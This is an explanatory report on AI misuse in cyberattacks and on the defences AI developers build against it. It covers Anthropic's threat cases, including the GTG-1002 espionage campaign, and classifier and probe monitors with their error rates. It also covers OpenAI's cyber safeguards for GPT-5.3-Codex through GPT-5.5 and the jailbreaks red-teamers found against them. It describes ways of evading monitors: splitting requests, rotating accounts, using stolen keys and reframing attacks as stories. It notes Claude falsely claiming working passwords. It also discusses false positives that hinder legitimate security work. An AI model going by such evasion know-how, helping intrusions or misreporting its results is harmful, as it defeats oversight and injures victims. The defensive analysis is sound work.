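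Anthropic found that attackers were delegating more of their work to the model. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It also described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows the main cyber cases. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people it has caught abusing AI.

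| Operation | Reach, by Anthropic's account | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Rebuilt malware when security products detected it |
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Data of about 200 client organisations taken through one software provider | Nearly all the work in that theft |
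| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched network equipment for flaws, with over a dozen possible zero-days in a month |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Scanned and attacked targets in parallel |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist | Access inside at least 14 of 42 political and related targets | Helped develop an exploit and managed other agents |

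In these cases the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger cyber safeguards, though its monitoring could have missed some.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe refusals case by case, so a refusal rate can't be calculated from their reports. Such a rate would also be hard to interpret, because attackers persist after being refused. In one influence operation aimed at Malaysia, Claude refused several requests, but the operator negotiated milder wording and kept making progress towards the same goal.

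### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. Anthropic's November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

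The operators chose the targets and connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source tools for penetration testing. They misled Claude about who they were and what the work was for, and it received separate technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude mapped the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. People made a few decisions, such as whether to begin exploitation and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and people spent two to ten minutes on their part.

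Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the pace, volume and pattern of the activity, which at its peak reached thousands of requests, several per second. No person could work at that speed, so the evidence for automation is good. The percentage is harder to assess because Anthropic did not publish the calculation. Claude also claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down.

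Anthropic gave no starting date for the campaign, so it is unclear how long it ran before the company noticed it. Some of Claude's work continued across sessions over several days. According to Anthropic, the deception kept the operators unnoticed for long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

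By then, the group had already taken data from some victims, and Anthropic found signs that it had passed its access to other teams for longer-term use. Banning an attacker from the model does not end its access to a victim's network. Only the victim can do that, so prompt notification is an important part of the response.

Critics objected that Anthropic had published too little evidence. Its report names no victims and gives no indicators of compromise, so outside defenders could not check their own systems for the group or test the claim that it was Chinese. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, since it argues in the same report that Claude's abilities make it crucial for defence. Still, a company seems unlikely to invent break-ins carried out with its own product, so the main claim, that someone used Claude in real intrusions, is fairly credible. Outsiders have only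 Anthropic's word for the attribution and the 80 to 90% figure.

Anthropic's next major report, published in September 2026, partly met this objection, intentionally or not. It gives network addresses, domain names and names of malware for several operations, and an Associated Press story carried by WDBO noted that it also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts. Anthropic adds that Microsoft had described one of GTG-20006's methods in July 2026, which gives outsiders a second account to compare. But The National (2026) quoted a user of the social network X who dismissed the new report as more claims that "cannot be verified".

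### Counting the attackers who were caught

Threat reports are good evidence that misuse happens and that developers catch some of it. They cannot be used to estimate what share developers catch, because nobody knows how many attackers went unnoticed. The published cases are also not a random sample. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it had found, and Guru and colleagues chose 832 accounts from a larger set of banned ones because their records were detailed enough to analyse.

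This makes trends hard to interpret. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year that Guru and colleagues studied to 56% in the second half. They interpret this as growing use of AI for live operations inside networks, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The way they selected accounts could also explain part of the rise, if investigators kept fuller records on dangerous accounts as the year went on.

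A few cases suggest that monitoring misses a good deal. Anthropic first identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers. GTG-50029's campaign lasted a month, and affiliates of ShinyHunters used one stolen account key for about three weeks. Monitoring is also probably better at catching attackers who are careless or very active. GTG-1002's sustained activity gave it away, but an attacker who asked for a little help each week would leave a much fainter pattern.

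### The need for records

Monitoring over time depends on stored conversations, but some customers choose zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. Live classifiers can still check each request, and the provider may still have billing and login records. However, if an account begins to look suspicious, investigators cannot read its earlier requests. They also cannot search old conversations when another company sends them a new indicator. In a case like GTG-1002, they would have little evidence from which to reconstruct the attack.

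Customers can have good reasons to ask for zero retention. A company that asks a model to check unreleased software may receive a list of its own unrepaired flaws, and a thief could exploit a stored copy. Defenders therefore have some of the strongest reasons to ask for zero retention, but their work also looks the most like an attacker's. If one of them is an impostor, or a criminal takes over the account, the provider has no stored conversations to use as evidence.

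A provider could keep only the conversations that a live classifier flags. This would protect most of a customer's data, but it would lose requests that look harmless individually, such as those for the three pieces of code in OpenAI's password case. Keeping all conversations for a short period would let the provider connect such requests during that time, and would catch fast campaigns better than slow ones. Both approaches give up some detection for privacy. Cloud platforms that resell a model may add their own retention rules.

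### Many accounts and many providers

Attackers can also break up the pattern by spreading their activity across many accounts. The operator of a fake-news network in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic attributed nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. The same method would also work for attacks on computer networks. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against all of them together.

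Stolen API keys are harder to deal with. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use the model, with the use billed to that customer. Someone who steals one can use the model for free, and the provider sees the activity under the name of a legitimate business. GTG-50029 mixed its requests with the real owner's traffic. In such a case, investigators have to separate the attacker's requests from the owner's, and shutting down the account would also cut off the victim.

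A developer can't see what an attacker does on other companies' models. OpenAI banned Chinese-language accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT about automating more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Stronger safeguards at one company may also push people towards another. Anthropic reported that staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the cyber abilities of its Fable model, gave up, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. An attacker can also run an openly published model on private machines, where no provider keeps records.

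### Sharing information among developers

Developers can learn some of what they cannot see themselves by sharing their findings with each other. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025, published a progress update in February 2026 and released a brief on information sharing and incident response in May 2026. According to the Forum, reports of real misuse help developers update their safeguards, but companies first need to trust one another and work through legal limits, privacy and commercial secrecy. Commercial secrecy is probably a serious obstacle, because the companies are direct competitors.

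AI developers already share some information case by case. After banning the operators of a network of fake dating apps, Anthropic passed its findings to the other developers whose models had powered parts of the service. It also sent Apple and Google information about the apps.

Public reports can serve the same purpose. After Anthropic exposed an influence operation in early 2025, OpenAI recognised the people behind it as a group it had disrupted the year before. OpenAI credited Anthropic's detailed and timely reporting for the connection. But by then the group had moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's. To prevent that, OpenAI would have had to share usable indicators when it first banned the accounts.

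## From 2025: classifiers that read the conversation

Account monitoring often catches attackers only after the model has helped them. Classifiers can act during the conversation, blocking a request before the model answers or stopping an answer partway through. In January 2025, Anthropic published the results of thousands of hours of attacks on such a system. A year later, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described versions that use little enough compute to run on all traffic. Anthropic's figures are for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, while Google DeepMind's are for cyberattacks, which are harder to screen for, as its error rates show.

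### Three kinds of classifier

A prompted language model is the easiest kind of classifier to set up. The developer gives an ordinary language model the conversation and an instruction to judge whether the user is seeking help with a cyberattack. This requires no training, and the developer can change the rule by rewriting the instruction. However, a second model has to read every conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost of a service if the second model is as capable as the first. A smaller model is cheaper but usually less accurate.

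*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of checking one conversation. Slightly simplified, it is:

cost = (input price × tokens read) + (output price × verdicts × tokens written per verdict)

Tokens are the word fragments that language models process. The number of verdicts matters because some monitors produce several and average them. The number of tokens read depends on how far back the monitor reads. In a conversation of ten messages with 100 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once reads 1,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads 5,500, but it has a better chance of detecting an attack spread over several requests.

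A custom-trained classifier is a language model that the developer has fine-tuned for this one task. The developer collects exchanges and labels each one harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0). The classifier gives each exchange a probability of harm, p, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the classifier gives a harmful exchange a score of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. The same score for a harmless exchange produces a loss of 2.3, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily. A specialised classifier can be fairly small. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, and the smallest of Google's ShieldGemma classifiers has 2 billion. Most of the resources go into collecting the examples and training the model.

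A linear probe doesn't read the text at all. It uses the activations of the model that is answering the user, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. Its formula is:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, and w is a list of weights of the same length, which the probe learns from labelled examples. The product w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight. The probe also learns the constant b, which is added to that sum. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total into p, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. For example, with h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, and p is about 0.73.

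A real probe has far more inputs but still needs little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Probes also add very little delay. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a separate classifier adds its running time to the model's, whereas a probe runs alongside the model, so the user waits only for the slower of the two. The probes in that study took less than a millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. The table compares the three kinds, mostly following the Frontier Model Forum.

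| Kind | Running cost | Added delay | Setup and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | Highest | Highest | Quick to set up; the developer edits the instruction |
| Custom-trained classifier | Medium | Medium | Slow to develop; needs new examples when rules or attacks change |
| Linear probe | Almost none | Almost none | Quick to train, but usually needs retraining for each new version of the guarded model |

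### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, addressed the shortage of labelled examples by having language models write them. The team at Anthropic began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The chemical weapons version permitted explanations of high-school chemistry and forbade content on purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers in each category. The team translated and paraphrased these examples and combined them with known jailbreaks. They also added harmless material from contractors so the classifiers would not learn to flag a whole subject. To cover a new danger, a developer can change the list and generate new examples.

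The system had two custom-trained classifiers. One checked the user's input. The other estimated, after each token the model wrote, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. This let users see text as the model wrote it instead of waiting for a check at the end.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and their best-known results don't all come from the same one. The first was a prototype covering CBRN weapons. The team invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 of them were active, and the team estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made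 it impractical to use.

The second version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds, and covered chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to less than 5%. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions. It also raised computing costs by 23.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted in three different ways to act as a classifier, was less robust, refused more harmless requests and cost more.

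The second version is therefore better evidence that classifiers can be practical, but it did not face the same sustained human attack as the prototype. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers had produced one universal jailbreak.

### A cheap check, then an expensive one

Most conversations are harmless, so running an expensive classifier on all of them wastes money. A two-stage system, or cascade, runs a cheap classifier on everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. Because a first-stage flag only triggers a second check, the developer can set the first stage to flag many more exchanges than it would be willing to block. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement for biology, in which a fast classifier detects the topic and a more expensive one then judges the content.

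Probes are well suited to the first stage. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model, while adding almost no computation.

Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's next-generation system, which responds to a weakness in the old one. The old output classifier checked answers without the questions that produced them, and testers obtained harmful answers that looked innocent on their own. Some of these jailbreaks made the model much less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two of them. An attacker might still find a jailbreak that reduces the model's capability less.

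The team therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the conversation before it. This was more robust but used about 50% more compute than the old system. To reduce this, the team used a cascade, in which a smaller classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the smaller one uses about a third of a unit, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. Replacing the smaller classifier with a probe removed nearly all of the first stage's compute. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which reduced the average to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous figure.

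Training such a probe is hard because each label applies to a whole exchange. An exchange that ends with a dangerous recipe may begin with an ordinary greeting, and the probe should not learn to flag greetings. Cunningham and colleagues first averaged the probe's raw scores (w·h + b) over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word could not trigger a block. They then weighted each position's loss in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. If the greeting scores −3 and the recipe 3, the recipe gets more than 99% of the weight. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalizes a single confident false alarm, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

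When the probe passes an exchange to the larger classifier, the system combines their raw scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The probe and a separate classifier share fewer errors than two separate classifiers do, so the combination catches attacks that either would miss alone.

The table shows the results. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

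| System | Compute, relative to the old system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

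The saving in compute is the most convincing result. If the old system added about 23.7% to the computation required, as in the first paper, 3.5% of that is an increase of less than 1%. The ranking by robustness is much less certain, because a second discovery against the final system would have raised its rate to 0.0101, worse than either of the two systems before it. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. But expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, with considerable effort and automated tools.

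Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own version of the old system refused only 0.073%. Against that version the improvement is modest, and the cascade without a probe refused slightly less. The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, which recorded the system's decisions without affecting users.

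### Why cyber is harder to classify

All these figures from Anthropic concern either CBRN weapons or only chemical weapons, so they are little evidence of how well its later cyber classifiers work, including those it put on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Google DeepMind's probes provide better evidence because Kramár and colleagues trained and tested them on cyber requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes the two companies' designs as strikingly similar and independently published, though Kramár and colleagues cited Anthropic's earlier work on probes.

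The table gives some of their results. The first two columns of figures show false positives, meaning legitimate requests that the classifier flagged. The other columns show attacks it missed.

| Classifier | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Legitimate security requests flagged | Short attack requests missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Attacks in very long inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
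| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 13.4% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% |
| Google DeepMind's selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% |

The simple probe missed nearly every attack in a very long input because it averaged its scores over the whole input. A short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code hardly changes that average. The selected probe averages scores over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The team could therefore train it on short inputs alone, whereas training a probe on long ones cost 22 times as much. Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies and tests programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The best of these performed about as well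 as the team's own.

Kramár and colleagues estimated that the selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a prompted model. They also tested a two-threshold cascade, which allowed requests with very low probe scores, blocked those with very high ones, and sent the rest to a prompted Gemini model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that sent fewer requests to Flash still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

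No classifier in the table is close to reliable. Even on short, plain attack requests, the best one missed about one in twelve. When another model rewrote the attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They suspect that some errors come from mislabelled examples, which is plausible because experts can disagree about what counts as an attack.

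Cyber requests are hard to classify partly because they resemble ordinary programming, one of the most common uses of language models. A biology filter can start by ignoring everything that isn't about biology. A similar filter for cyber would probably send far more traffic for closer review, because ordinary code also handles passwords, network connections and files.

More fundamentally, the correct label may depend on something outside the text. Suppose 100 people send the identical request to find a flaw in some server code, and ten of them are intruders. A classifier that sees only the text must give all 100 the same score, and the score that minimises its average loss is 0.1. A larger model or more training examples would not change this. Earlier messages in the conversation can provide some context, but users can lie in them.

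A developer can avoid part of the problem by judging what the answer would contribute to an attack, as Linder and colleagues proposed for refusals. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of language models, separates security analysis from proof-of-concept code and working exploits, and scores how much each answer reduces the work left for an attacker. Labels of this kind would describe something a classifier can detect. Google DeepMind's probes would benefit only partly, since they score the request and not the answer. A probe that follows the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does, could allow an explanation of a flaw but stop the response when the model begins writing the exploit.

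### Rare attackers and false alarms

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. In an invented example, a service has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious. The first stage catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Malicious sessions | Legitimate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | 9,999 |
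| Still flagged after the second stage | about 86 | about 200 |

After the first stage, only 95 of the 10,094 flagged sessions are malicious. If the service blocked them all, it would turn away about 105 legitimate users for every attacker. The second stage keeps the flags on 90% of the malicious sessions and 2% of the legitimate ones, which leaves about 286 sessions, 30% of them malicious. The second classifier takes more compute to run, but it reads only about 1% of the traffic.

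The drawback is that the system misses 14 attacks, five at the first stage and nine at the second. The second stage can't catch the first five because it never receives them, so a developer would normally set the first stage to catch as much as possible.

A real second stage might not do as well. The 9,999 false flags are legitimate sessions that looked suspicious to the first stage, and many would come from defenders testing their own systems. Correctly clearing 98% of these sessions is much harder than recognising a recipe request as harmless. The share of malicious sessions could also rise quickly if attackers learned that the service was easy to exploit.

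### Where to set the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate users. In the next table, only the second-stage threshold changes from the invented example.

| Second-stage threshold | True flags kept | False flags kept | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Legitimate sessions blocked |
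|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 10% | 93 | 7 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 86 | 14 | 200 |
| High | 60% | 0.3% | 57 | 43 | 30 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches seven more attackers but also blocks 800 more legitimate sessions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each attacker could do. It might be worthwhile if the seven were likely to shut down hospitals, but hardly so if they wanted help with a crude phishing email.

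Developers make this judgement in different ways. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives, such as an increase of no more than 0.5 percentage points on one set of everyday conversations, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to wrongly flagging ordinary traffic, 5 to missing an attack, and 2 to wrongly flagging a legitimate security request. One extra percentage point of false flags on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as 10 points of missed attacks or 25 points of false flags on security work.

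These weights make sense for a service whose users mostly have nothing to do with security, but they give defenders a disproportionate share of the false flags. If 20,000 of the million sessions were legitimate security work and nearly all the rest were ordinary coding, the selected probe's error rates would produce about 1,340 false flags on the security sessions and 6,860 on the others. Defenders would account for 2% of the sessions but 16% of the false flags.

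The threshold for flagging a request matters less to legitimate users if the response is milder than a block. In 2026, OpenAI began rerouting some flagged requests in Codex, its coding agent, to a less capable model. Anthropic was stricter with Fable 5, deliberately blocking some probably harmless requests as a safety margin so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

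## February to May 2026: the first models released with live cyber blocking

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent, and for the first time applied the cyber safeguards that its Preparedness Framework requires at the High level. OpenAI had no proof that the model had reached that level, but applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule this out, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more certain in a post on X, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). The evidence in the system card supports the more cautious account.

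### Why OpenAI could not rule out High

OpenAI studied cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. It chose a test and set a threshold for each skill. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds.

| Test | What the model must do | Result (GPT-5.2-Codex in brackets) | What the test leaves out |
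|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Solve hacking puzzles that need several steps | About the same as GPT-5.2-Codex | Running a whole campaign, deceiving people, adapting to a defender |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing the source code | 90% (87%) | Flaws in operating systems and other software outside the web |
| Cyber Range | Carry out a long attack on a simulated network | 12 of 15 scenarios (8 of 15) | Defenders who might interrupt the attack, and the clutter of a real network |

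Because of these gaps, OpenAI treats success on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High. Some of the differences from the previous model were also small. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High on consistency, which CVE-Bench is meant to measure. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the difference between 87% and 90% is about three runs out of 102. The difference on Cyber Range is much larger, but a model passes a scenario there if it succeeds once in 16 attempts, so the result is better evidence of the model's peak ability than of its reliability.

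In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of runs on simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It did about the same at evading detection (53% against 52%) and slightly worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72% against 75%). It solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of longer attacks with several stages.

OpenAI's uncertainty therefore seems genuine, and the precaution was reasonable. The added safeguards would inconvenience some legitimate users for a few months if the model was below High, but if it was at High, waiting for proof could have meant waiting until attackers had misused it.

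### The first three layers

The safeguards all use the same written policy, which sorts cyber requests into three groups. Low-risk dual use covers ordinary and educational security work. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation, large-scale scanning and autonomous vulnerability research by agents. The third group is harmful actions that go beyond dual use, such as stealing passwords or deploying malware on someone else's system. A maintainer's request for help with an unchecked input would probably count as low-risk dual use, but it may become high-risk if she also asks for a sophisticated exploit to prove the flaw is real.

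The first layer is training. OpenAI later wrote that it had begun cyber-specific safety training with GPT-5.2. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk requests, to leave the riskiest detail out of its answers to high-risk ones, and to refuse harmful actions. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex followed the policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex but slightly less often than GPT-5.2 Thinking, which was less helpful with legitimate work.

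The second layer is a live two-stage monitor, like the one OpenAI already used for biology. A fast topic classifier detects conversations about cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the safety reasoner, then sorts each of these conversations into one of the policy's groups. The monitor covers the user's prompts and the model's answers and tool use.

OpenAI published the recall of both stages, which is the share of relevant content each one catches. It also published the safety reasoner's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct.

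| Part of the monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Above 90% | Not given |
| Safety reasoner, on users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Safety reasoner, on the model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

On these figures, about 63% of the prompts and 76% of the answers that the reasoner flagged were false positives. OpenAI deliberately accepted more false positives in order to catch more dangerous exchanges. It also tested the reasoner on hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and requests on the border between low and high risk. The figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary traffic, where most legitimate requests are easier to recognise but harmful ones are also much rarer.

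The two stages can also miss different attacks. If the topic classifier misses 10% of harmful prompts and the reasoner misses 22% of the rest, the monitor catches about 70% of all harmful prompts. The true figure could be higher, since the classifier presumably recognises a blatant attack request as cyber more easily than a borderline one.

In the third layer, OpenAI adds up an account's flags over time, and automated systems or human experts review the serious cases. The account may then receive a warning, lose access to advanced cyber capabilities, or be suspended or banned. Businesses that serve many people through one API account can attach an identifier to each user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

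False positives weaken this layer too. OpenAI lists limited precision among the remaining risks because reviewers have to search for real attackers among many innocent users, which can delay detection. It also lists a risk it describes as under-studied, that an attacker could split a campaign into small requests that are each low-risk.

### Fallback to GPT-5.2

When the monitors detected suspicious cyber activity, OpenAI usually sent the traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for Codex users, says this would affect a very small portion of traffic. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the fallback could apply to a single request, but repeated flags could move all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2. Users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for defenders.

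A maintainer whom the system has misjudged still gets an answer from a fallback, but not from a block. A fallback also restricts attackers less than a block does. OpenAI had run 11 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios on GPT-5.2 Thinking, which passed seven, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten of the same 11. The fallback therefore removed some of the newer model's advantage but left an attacker with a fairly capable assistant, restrained by its own refusals.

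### The first complaints

The fallback caused trouble for people doing ordinary development. Vaughan points to dozens of false positives reported in the public GitHub repository for Codex. An error rate can't be calculated from these reports, because they leave out users who never complained and requests the monitors handled correctly, but they are consistent with the low precision in OpenAI's own tests.

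Some users could also have been rerouted without realising it. OpenAI's page said that only the latest test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a notice, and that other versions would follow within days. Until then, users of those versions could tell mainly from the name of the responding model in the API logs. A developer who did not check the logs might have attributed poorer answers to GPT-5.3-Codex.

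OpenAI extended the notices, asked users to report mistakes through a feedback command, and said it was recalibrating its classifiers. It also planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. This last change would matter most to people who do security work only occasionally, because suspicious-looking tests would no longer affect their unrelated programming.

### How the safeguards held up against attack

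OpenAI paid outside testers to attack the safety reasoner for 3,526 hours before the launch. In one campaign, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against six example requests. They found six jailbreaks that worked on all the requests and another 14 that worked on at least four. That averages one fully successful jailbreak every 229 hours, though OpenAI noticed that skilled groups needed less time and some less skilled groups found nothing.

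In the other campaign, testers looked for harmful prompts and answers that the reasoner should have blocked. Experts confirmed 132 misses in 2,151 hours, about one every 16 hours. Both campaigns used earlier models, and in both the reasoner blocked whatever it flagged. The results are therefore evidence about the reasoner but provide little evidence about the fallback that customers encountered.

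The UK's AI Security Institute took much less time, developing a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded on 77.8% of OpenAI's test requests when testers allowed up to 200 attempts at each. Trying a request 200 times would leave a conspicuous record, so account-level enforcement might catch an attacker who did this, but possibly too late, since one success could be all the attacker needs.

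OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that jailbreaks would be hard to find, that it would still be monitoring anyone who found one, and that it could fix known weaknesses quickly. The institute's result makes the first argument look weak, at least for expert attackers. The other two are stronger, but they depend on OpenAI noticing the attack.

### What changed with GPT-5.4

GPT-5.4 Thinking followed within six weeks. It was slightly weaker than GPT-5.3-Codex on Cyber Range, passing 11 scenarios, but OpenAI kept the High classification. OpenAI also replaced the fallback for cyber requests with a system that treats customers differently depending on whether OpenAI keeps their records.

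For unverified customers with zero data retention, classifiers block individual messages they flag as high-risk, which makes up for the missing records. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* lists this blocking among the main additions. For other customers, OpenAI relies more on monitoring the account and acting afterwards. A security firm that keeps its code out of OpenAI's records therefore faces stricter blocking than an ordinary user, unless it verifies itself.

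The blocks are asynchronous. The classifier runs alongside the model, which avoids delaying every answer, but part of a harmful answer could reach the user before the block takes effect.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to make fewer unjustified refusals. On difficult examples from real traffic, 97.8% of its responses were acceptable under the safety policy, compared with 96.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. On synthetic examples, the figure fell from 99.3% to 98.7%. These small differences are mildly encouraging because training a model to refuse less could easily have made it less safe.

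The old fallback may have remained in some places. Vaughan was still describing it on 30 April, perhaps because it continued to apply to GPT-5.3-Codex users.

### GPT-5.5 and blocking for unverified users

By the release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, the High classification rested on test results and no longer on caution. The model passed 14 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios and solved seven of Irregular's 11 CyScenarioBench challenges, compared with five for GPT-5.4. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), Irregular judges that the model could give significant uplift to a novice or moderately skilled attacker. The AI Security Institute reported that the model completed a simulated corporate attack in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and the simulation had no active defences.

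OpenAI ruled out the Critical level for GPT-5.5 after testing it on real, widely used software. The model sustained research over several days and found credible flaws, but it did not turn them into a complete working exploit. It was weakest at judging which leads deserved more work.

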